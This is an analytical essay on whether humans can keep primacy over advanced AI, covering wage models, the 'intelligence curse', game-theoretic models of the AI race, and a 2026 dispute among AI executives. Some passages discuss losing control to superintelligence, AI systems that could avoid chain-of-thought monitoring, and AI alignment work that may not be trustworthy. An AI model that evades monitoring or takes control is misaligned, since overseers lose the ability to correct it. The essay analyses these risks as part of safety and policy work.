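Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently, because the time it spends on one product can't be spent on another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe the hope that the same will hold for AI. Even if AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, it might still find it worthwhile to trade with people, because its time is limited too.

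Suppose an AI system can draft 60 contracts or answer 120 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer six letters. The AI is faster at both. But in the time each needs to answer one letter, the AI could draft half a contract and the person only a sixth of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If she answers six, she saves the AI three minutes, in which it can draft three more contracts. Both can gain from this arrangement.

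Comparative advantage guarantees that a worker will still have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If an AI can do in three minutes what takes her an hour, nobody will pay her more for that hour than three minutes of the AI's time costs. If the AI costs $2 an hour, she can earn at most ten cents an hour.

Horses had the same problem on American farms, which had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

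### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo turns this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. He assumes that enough computing power can do any job and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work produces what the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as food, energy, science and national security. Supplementary work is everything the economy could grow without, and his examples include hospitality, crafts, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

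In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, and comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people grew food while machines produced ever more of everything else, food would hold back growth and its price would soar until farming was automated too. From then on, an employer can buy computing power instead of hiring a worker, so her wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace her.

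In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is A × (Q + C), where Q is the supply of computing power, C is the amount needed to replace all the workers, and A is what each unit produces. Labour's share of income is C / (Q + C). Suppose an economy has 100 workers, one unit of computing power could replace each worker, and each unit produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
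|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The workers in this example never take a pay cut, but their share of income falls towards zero as the owners of computing power receive nearly all the growth. A worker whose skills took only a tenth of a unit to copy would earn $5,000. People keep some supplementary jobs because automating them isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) reported this result as meaning that most work isn't important enough to automate. Those jobs pay less than automating them would cost, since otherwise employers would automate them.

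Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This protects workers as a group, but a particular translator or accountant could still end up much worse off. When the pace of automation depends on progress in software, he expects some wages to drop suddenly as AI learns the last task that a worker's skills were good for. The argument also holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, workers in the zone without AI have to outbid data centres for them, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think people might lose access to necessities. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together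 would rise even if it didn't, but such a rise helps landowners more than their tenants.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the model's predictions striking, and note that they concern a world with both this kind of AI and abundant computing power. The model gives no date for that world. It also deals with income, whereas premise 2 is about security, and for security the important result may be the division between the two kinds of work. Restrepo's list of bottlenecks includes decision-making, policing and national security, so machines would take over the work that has given people influence over their governments. The economy could grow without any work left only to people, so a strike by the people doing it would put little pressure on anyone. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that we would not be missed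 in the world he models.

### The intelligence curse

Some oil-rich countries treat their citizens worse than poorer countries do. Their governments, which political scientists call rentier states, live on oil revenue and have little need of a skilled or contented population. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse in their 2025 essay series of the same name. They think markets have good reason to invest in people today because people are both the producers and the customers. But they expect companies and governments that earn their money from AI to get little return on schools, salaries or unemployment support, and therefore to stop paying for them. In their account, the change would begin with freezes on hiring junior staff, and layoffs would then work their way up each company.

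In an earlier version of the essay, Drago wrote that AI is more like coal or oil than the plough, because only very rich organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks, because anyone with the files can copy a model, and several companies give theirs away. But the chips and power stations needed to run AI on a large scale are about as hard to copy as an oil field.

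The analogy with oil states also understates the danger in one respect, because those states still need people to guard their rulers and staff their ministries, and they sell their oil to economies full of workers. A state that ran on sufficiently capable AI might not need people for any of this.

Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained one of the best-governed countries in the world. It taxes oil profits at 78%, puts the state's oil revenue into a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, and normally spends only about the fund's expected return each year. But Norway had been a parliamentary democracy since the 1880s and already had honest courts and civil servants when it found oil. People usually conclude that a resource does little harm to institutions that already work. If so, it matters a good deal that many of the leading AI companies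 are in the United States, an old democracy, although few people would claim that its institutions work as well as Norway's.

Norway is only a partial test, though, because its government has always needed its citizens. Most adults work and pay income tax, and the army conscripts both men and women. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large inflow of oil money, but it is weak evidence about whether they would survive if the state no longer needed workers or soldiers.

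Kuwait is closer to what Drago and Laine fear. Its citizens have long enjoyed state jobs, subsidies and no income tax, and for decades they elected a fairly lively parliament. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship and, with it, their claim to many of those benefits. The state had not needed much of Kuwaitis' work or taxes, and they had little to bargain with when the emir changed course.

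### Pensioners, property and police

Many people who do no paid work are still secure. A retired teacher may own her flat, draw a pension and vote, and politicians are careful not to upset her. Similar rights might protect everyone. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give each citizen a share of the growth from AI, along with lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital, according to the Ukrainian ITnews report *OpenAI (ChatGPT) заявила про початок ери суперінтелекту*. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing the returns.

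These proposals address the worry about wages quite well. The economy in the last row of the table produces $500 million a year with 100 workers, so even a modest tax could make all of them rich. That still leaves the question of whether anyone would keep collecting the tax and paying out the money.

The teacher's pension is safe partly because other people work. Younger workers pay for it, and they accept this because they have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. The judge who would hear her case and the officer who would enforce the judgment want pensions too. If machines replaced the workers, the judge and the officer, everyone would be as dependent as the teacher, and no people would be left in the jobs that fund and protect pensions.

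Owning shares seems safer than receiving benefits, because a government has to act to take property away but can let benefits shrink by doing nothing. Shares and votes, like the authority of a company's board, still last only while somebody is willing to enforce them. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police were waiting but did not fire, and the government fell within weeks. Obedient machines would have fired if their commander had ordered it. Replacing police and soldiers with such machines would remove one of the oldest protections people have against their rulers, which is that those ordered to use force may refuse. A few people could then seize power more easily, and even without a plot, officials would have less reason to fear the public.

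Engineers could instead build police and military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. People's rights would then depend on who could change the AI's instructions. A single minister with that power could remove those rights whenever it suited him. But if any change needed the agreement of courts, legislators and officials who answer to different people, the public might keep both its income and its influence even when machines did nearly everything better, and premise 2 would be false as stated. Nobody has built such an arrangement. People would have to secure it while governments still need their taxes and police officers can still refuse to fire, because afterwards they would depend on the government's goodwill to get it.

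## When holding back serves every competitor

Courts and legislators who controlled the instructions of police machines would sometimes have to refuse what a company or a government badly wanted, and so would anyone enforcing a limit on how capable AI may become. According to premise 3, companies and governments should welcome such limits, because each does better if people remain the most capable actors. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when two competitors share that interest.

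### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells it with two partners in crime whom police have caught. Each can betray the other or stay silent, and betrayal brings a shorter sentence whatever the other does. So both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had both stayed silent. They can understand all this and still end up worse off, because each would do better by betraying a partner who stayed silent.

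In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whatever he expects the other to hunt. Both prefer the stag, so neither is tempted to cheat, but they will still hunt hares if they don't trust each other.

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once the danger is large enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race between states a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the level of risk.

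### A worked example

Suppose two developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. All the numbers here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 10. A developer that wins a race and keeps control of its AI gets 20, and the other gets 2. If humans lose control, both get −100. A developer racing alone loses control with probability p. If both race, they take fewer precautions, so the probability rises to 1.2p, and each is equally likely to win.

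A developer that races alone has an expected payoff of 20 × (1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p. Its rival, which holds back, expects 2 − 102p. If both race, each averages 11 when control holds, so each expects 11 × (1 − 1.2p) − 120p, or 11 − 133.2p. The table gives one developer's expected payoff at four levels of risk.

| Risk if one races (p) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Kind of game |
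|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 19.4 | 1.5 | 10.3 | Both prefer a race |
| 5% | 10 | 14 | −3.1 | 4.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 10 | 2 | −13.3 | −9.0 | Stag hunt |
| 35% | 10 | −22 | −33.7 | −35.6 | Holding back is always best |

Racing together beats joint restraint when 11 − 133.2p is more than 10, which means the risk p is below about 0.75%. Below that level, the developers have no shared interest in restraint. Racing alone beats joint restraint when 20 − 120p is more than 10, which means p is below about 8.3%. Between these two figures, both developers would benefit from an agreement to hold back, but each would gain by breaking it while the other keeps it.

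When p is above 8.3%, neither developer wants to race against a rival that holds back. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too, as long as 11 − 133.2p is greater than 2 − 102p, which is true up to about 28.8%. Above that, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so the developers don't need an agreement.

In the example, premise 3 is true for a developer that thinks the risk is 15% but false for one that thinks it is 5%, because the second developer would get 14 instead of 10 by racing alone. Whether competitors share an interest in human primacy therefore depends on how dangerous the race is, not only on whether disaster would be bad for everyone.

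The 8.3% limit depends only on how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. Compared with joint restraint, a win adds 10 and losing control subtracts 110, which is 11 times as much, so the limit is one in 12. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses the same rule. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect this limit, although people usually give fear of losing as their reason for racing.

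Fear of losing affects how much the developers need to trust each other to hold back. At a 10% risk, a developer in the example should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. At a 15% risk, a likelihood of 35% is enough.

The 28.8% limit is much more fragile, because it assumes that a second racer adds a fifth to the risk. If the second racer added nothing, a developer whose rival was racing would do better to race too at any risk below 100%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomy conclusion by similar reasoning. It argues that because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, the catastrophe cancels out of their calculations, and the fear that the other side will get there first determines what each does. In the example, the catastrophe nearly cancels out for a developer that is certain its rival will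 race, but it doesn't cancel at all for one that expects its rival to hold back, because its own decision to race would create the danger.

### When competitors disagree about the risk

Developers act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose developer A thinks the risk is 5% and developer B thinks it is 15%. A will race whatever B does. B would prefer to hold back if A did, but since A won't, B races too, even though its expected value from doing so is −9. If B thought the risk was 35%, it would hold back, and A would be content to race alone.

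One confident competitor is therefore enough to start a race. Christiano estimates that hasty development would lead to a takeover about half the time, which is far above 28.8%. A developer who believed this would hold back, but that wouldn't stop a rival who thought the estimate absurd.

Many formal models leave such disagreements out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and assumes that both see the same benefits and risks. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk of acceleration. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model also assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, so the two can agree to build it more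 carefully but can't agree not to build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time to a later set of RAND models, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

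The model also sets how much the teams mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its precautions slightly is slightly more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more dangerous when it would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the better odds of winning no longer outweigh the added danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they stop at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams. With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and five teams, that level is 2/5, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The paper's formulas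 give the following chances of disaster for the same maximum capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and greater enmity always does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for far more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With a maximum capability of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 0.75% to 0.04%.

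Their most surprising finding is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Once they know everyone's, the leading team can take full precautions if the runner-up is far behind, but has to cut them to stay in front if the runner-up is close. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

These chances of disaster are high partly because the paper sets the value of a disaster at 0 and never lower, so at full enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's success. Hardly anyone who takes human extinction seriously would agree. Restraint is attractive in the worked example because losing the race still brings 2, while losing control brings −100.

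### Disaster worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint co-written by Aguirre, removes this restriction and argues that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing loses control 15% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be any multiple of that.

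If two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all race, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Between those ratios, the states are in a stag hunt, where pausing is best only if the other state also pauses, so each needs to trust the other.

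When states are unequal, the stronger one may pause while the weaker one races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion" and that the worked example can't produce. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of races in which both made the same choice. It would pause whatever its rival did once losing control was about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, because it would probably win anyway. The weaker state would keep racing until losing control was about 3.6 times as bad, because cutting corners gives it its only real chance. Between those two thresholds, the danger would come from the weaker state.

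Their evidence that states are approaching the point where a pause would benefit them consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new safety institutes. These show that concern has grown, but they give little indication of how much military or economic advantage a government would give up.

There is also a problem with using this model to defend human primacy, because a state that pauses in it can still be the first to build superintelligence, without any risk. Armstrong and colleagues likewise allow a team to win with complete safety. Both models therefore show when competitors would choose to be careful, not when they would choose never to build machines more capable than people. If Aguirre is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, no amount of care would make the safe win in these models possible, and the case for restraint would be stronger than it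 is in either model. If he is wrong, competitors might agree to take their time and still give up human primacy.

### Holding back by degrees

Real developers have more than two choices. They can also race with better precautions or slow down for a year. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that speed also changes the risk. Progress in safety research depends partly on help from AI systems at each level of capability, and in a race these systems have less time to help before more capable ones replace them. The worked example treats p as fixed, but developers who slowed down together would probably lower it.

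Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster adds to a danger that all three share, so each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The binding rule that is best for the three companies as a group would stretch development to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Even a joint delay of at most 12 months would cut that chance to 47%.

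A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less. If one of the three adopted the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power spent on this research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model the companies would keep racing.

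Gan says that his figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. He also set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on this research, so we can't use the model to learn how fiercely real companies compete. The more useful result is the difference between the effects of one company holding back and of a rule that applies to all of them. That difference remains large when he varies how much the restrained company slows down.

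### Catching a cheat

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape if each player can see what the other is doing and respond. In the worked example, if the developers agree to hold back when the risk is 5%, one of them could race in secret and expect 14 instead of 10. But if inspectors discover this early enough for the other developer to join the race on equal terms, the cheat can expect only 4.3. A developer therefore does better by keeping the agreement if inspectors would catch cheating that early in more than about 41% of cases. At a risk of 2%, they would have to catch it in about 82% of cases, because a joint race would be a milder punishment. An agreement needs more reliable inspections when the parties think the danger is smaller.

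If inspectors never failed, the agreement would hold at any risk above 0.75%, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat unless it fears the other will, so the inspectors' job is to reassure each side that the other is still complying.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a similar result from a more realistic model. Two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, keeping pace remains a stable choice, but racing at full speed no matter what does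 not. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, and can see each other's progress, they can sustain restraint whenever both prefer it to a joint race, as long as each is ready to race if the other does.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so one can speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if this delay is short enough. They suggest companies could shorten it by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow the work from inside the company.

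This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in what competitors can do with that knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to take fewer. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to what they learn, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to follow. Openness is therefore most useful when competitors have already agreed on what to hold each other to, and publishing their progress without such an agreement could do harm.

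Neither the worked example nor Fudenberg and Koh's model includes false alarms, in which inspectors report cheating that hasn't happened. If the agreed response to cheating is to race, a false alarm starts the same race as a real violation. Competitors would need some way to check an accusation before acting on it, but each week of checking would add a week to a real cheater's lead.

### Sharing the winnings

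Competitors can also make winning less attractive. Suppose the developers in the worked example agree that the winner will pay the loser 9, leaving each with 11. A developer that races alone can then expect 11 − 111p, which is better than joint restraint only if the risk p is below about 0.9%. If its rival races, a developer does better to hold back and collect its share than to race too and add to the danger. Above 0.9%, holding back is therefore best whatever the rival does. A smaller payment of 4 also helps, lowering the highest risk at which the developers face a prisoner's dilemma from 8.3% to 5.2%, and the highest risk at which they face a stag hunt from 28.8% to 18.4%.

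In the other models too, competitors have more reason to hold back when they lose less by coming second. In *Racing to the Precipice*, lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster because a team loses less when another team succeeds. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if the losing state keeps 30% of what the winner gets, losing control needs to be only about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 1.6 times, for a joint pause between equals to be stable. Gan calculates that if the commercial prize didn't depend on who arrived first, the three companies would, even without a common rule, take 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%.

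Disagreement about the risk can even make a payment worthwhile for both developers. Developer A, which thinks the risk is 5%, expects to gain 4 by racing alone instead of holding back with B. If B, which thinks the risk is 15%, offers A a payment of 5 to hold back, A should accept. B is left with 5 instead of the −9 it expects from a race. But such deals reward confidence, so a developer that hopes to be paid for holding back has a reason to claim that it isn't worried.

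An agreement to share the winnings has a more serious weakness, because the winner pays only after it has won. If it controls a superintelligence by then, it may be the most capable actor in the world, and no court could make it keep its promise. Competitors who expect this will put little trust in the promise and race as before. Paying a rival now to hold back is safer, since the payments can stop as soon as inspectors find the rival racing.

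## How far AI researchers and company leaders agree

The models of racing treat each company or state as a single player with one estimate of the risk. But companies are made up of people, and AI researchers at rival companies read the same papers and often change employers. Premise 3 would be more plausible if these researchers agreed about human primacy, because no company can yet build superintelligence without them.

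### Reasons that survive a change of employer

An AI researcher has at least four reasons to want humans to remain the most capable actors, whichever company or country she works for.

The most obvious reason for a researcher to fear continuing to build advanced AI is that she would share in any disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by building systems that could improve themselves. Evan Hubinger agreed with him and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%, according to Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* Working for the company that wins the race would not protect a researcher from extinction. But Amjad Masad, whose company Replit builds on Anthropic's models, told Olson that AI agents won't be that much better than humans and that bottlenecks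 on intelligence will take years to solve. A researcher who agrees with Masad has much less to fear from continuing.

She also can't know whose values a superintelligence would serve. By the time one exists, her company's founders may have lost control of the company, a government may have taken it over, or training may have given the AI aims that nobody chose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). An engineer several levels below him has more reason to worry, because she has less say in those decisions. The argument is weakest for people at the top, who may expect the AI to follow their instructions.

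Her third reason is that a handover might be impossible to reverse. If machines had replaced the soldiers, judges and officials who enforce election results, or could defeat them, nobody could enforce a decision to take power back. A decision to keep humans in the lead, by contrast, can be changed later if it proves mistaken.

The last reason applies even to someone who is optimistic about rule by machines. Suppose she thinks a handover has an 80% chance of going well, and values a good handover at 100, a bad one at 0 and a continued human lead at 50. (These numbers are invented.) A handover today is worth 80 on average, so she would choose it if the choice were now or never. But if ten years of research would tell her whether it would go well, she could accept a good handover and refuse a bad one. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 90, before subtracting anything for the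 delay. It is better to wait as long as the delay takes less than 12.5 off the value of a good handover.

This calculation assumes the research would give her an answer. If she learned nothing from it, she would face the same gamble ten years later and would have lost ten years of benefits. It also assumes humans can keep the lead in the meantime. If a rival is about to hand over power anyway, she can't preserve the choice by waiting.

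Being able to choose later is a reason to wait, but it doesn't settle whether humans should keep the lead permanently. The few researchers who hope that machines will eventually run the world can accept this reason today, and so can people who dread that outcome. The two groups would start to disagree once the research seemed finished.

### What researchers have said and signed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecasts gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than a similar survey had found a year earlier. So Ball is right that many people in the field expect humans to lose their lead, at least when machines are compared with unaided people. The survey gives much less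 support to the idea that they agree on whether this is good or bad.

About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents asked about AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents were probably giving rough impressions rather than calculated probabilities.

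They were also divided about the pace of AI progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one. A researcher can want faster progress in medicine and still want humans to stay in the lead, but the survey didn't ask about that. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also predates nearly all of the progress that started the present dispute.

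Open letters state a position more clearly than surveys do, but only people who agree with them sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. They agreed that the risk was serious, but not on how large it was or what would cause it, and signing did not commit them to stop building AI.

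OpenAI's other publications from 2023 indicate what a signatory of the extinction statement could still believe. *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised that the company would act as if the risks were existential, but said that stopping the development of artificial general intelligence forever was neither possible nor desirable. *Governance of superintelligence*, published eight days before the statement, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Such a limit would delay the point at which AI becomes more capable than humans, but would not prevent it.

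In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre and Tegmark helped to found, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It demanded much more, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton and Bengio, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

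The executives had therefore joined the scientists in describing the danger, but not in calling for a ban that would have stopped their own companies' work. This doesn't show that they thought a ban was undesirable, since they may have thought it unworkable. Signing the call for a ban also doesn't commit anyone to keeping humans the most capable actors permanently, because a signatory can still want superintelligence to be built once scientists and the public accept it.

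### The November 2026 dispute

A year later, executives were publicly competing to defend human control. OpenAI had already written in *Built for broad benefit* in June 2026 that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Altman went further in a post on X in early November, saying that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that he had told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

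On 16 November, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026), Altman mocked the offer of a cure for cancer in return for life as a "labrador", looked after by machines but with no influence over the future. He called it "a terrible sales pitch". For more than a decade, Elon Musk has warned that people's future under superintelligence could resemble that of pet Labradors. He supports technology that would join the human brain to computers so that people keep an advantage. Of the executives in the dispute, he comes closest to defending human primacy itself, although he would alter humans to preserve it.

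Altman also discussed the subject with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. He called a gradual handover a terrible idea and wanted to avoid one, whether accidental or deliberate. But he admitted that he and Brockman differed on how to prevent it, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*. Brockman said one difficulty is that researchers currently monitor models partly by reading the steps the models write out as they work, but more advanced systems can do more of the work without writing it down.

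On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X, two days after the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Wang treated the proof as a sign that the hard part of building more capable AI was over. He thought AI was now intelligent enough to greatly surpass humans in every field, but still lacked specialist know-how, experiments and "plumbing". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

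Wang accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but the Free Press Journal pointed out that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a professor of statistics at Berkeley, agreed with the essay's main argument but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene.

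Wang and Altman both warned against a loss of control, but they described different ways it could happen. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), Altman was asking people not to give control away, while Wang doubted that they would be able to exercise it. A promise never to hand over power addresses only Altman's worry.

Yann LeCun, another of the field's pioneers, rejected the forecast. He pointed to the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots, and said that current systems fail at many routine tasks that children can do. If he is right, people will keep their lead for a long time without any agreement to protect it. His objection doesn't imply that they should give it up, so he and Wang may disagree only about when the question will arise.

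On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that executives were pushing back against a view it called common inside Anthropic. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, it said some employees associated with Amodei had come to believe that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report and the company's response, a spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve human control.

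This claim warrants caution because outsiders can't tell how many employees hold the view, and Anthropic's rivals benefit if people believe it. Zvi thinks the report's attribution to "top AI executives" largely reflects a line that often comes from OpenAI. He found that Amodei has consistently spoken in public against handing over power. The closest Zvi found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts went through full corporate approval.

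Amodei replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. This position is stronger than saying that AI would govern badly, because it would hold even if AI governed well.

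He then separated governing society from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole software program. His views on automating tasks were "mixed". He thought it could save many lives, but accepted that society might want to limit AI's role in building its successors, slow some uses to protect jobs, and treat AI's work on alignment with caution because people may not be able to trust it. He added that people might prefer to do some things themselves. He accused other chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

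The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes earlier remarks that Amodei did not discuss in his reply. Late in 2024 he said he expected AI systems to become "the leaders" and to give orders to people and to other AI. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives or safety are at stake. Neither remark contradicts his reply, because the first is a prediction rather than a recommendation and the second could refer to single tasks, such as reading a scan. But they make it harder to say when giving AI a task becomes letting it govern. The owners of Ball's imaginary company lost control without deciding to give it up, and a ministry could lose control of benefit claims, police patrols and draft laws in the same way.

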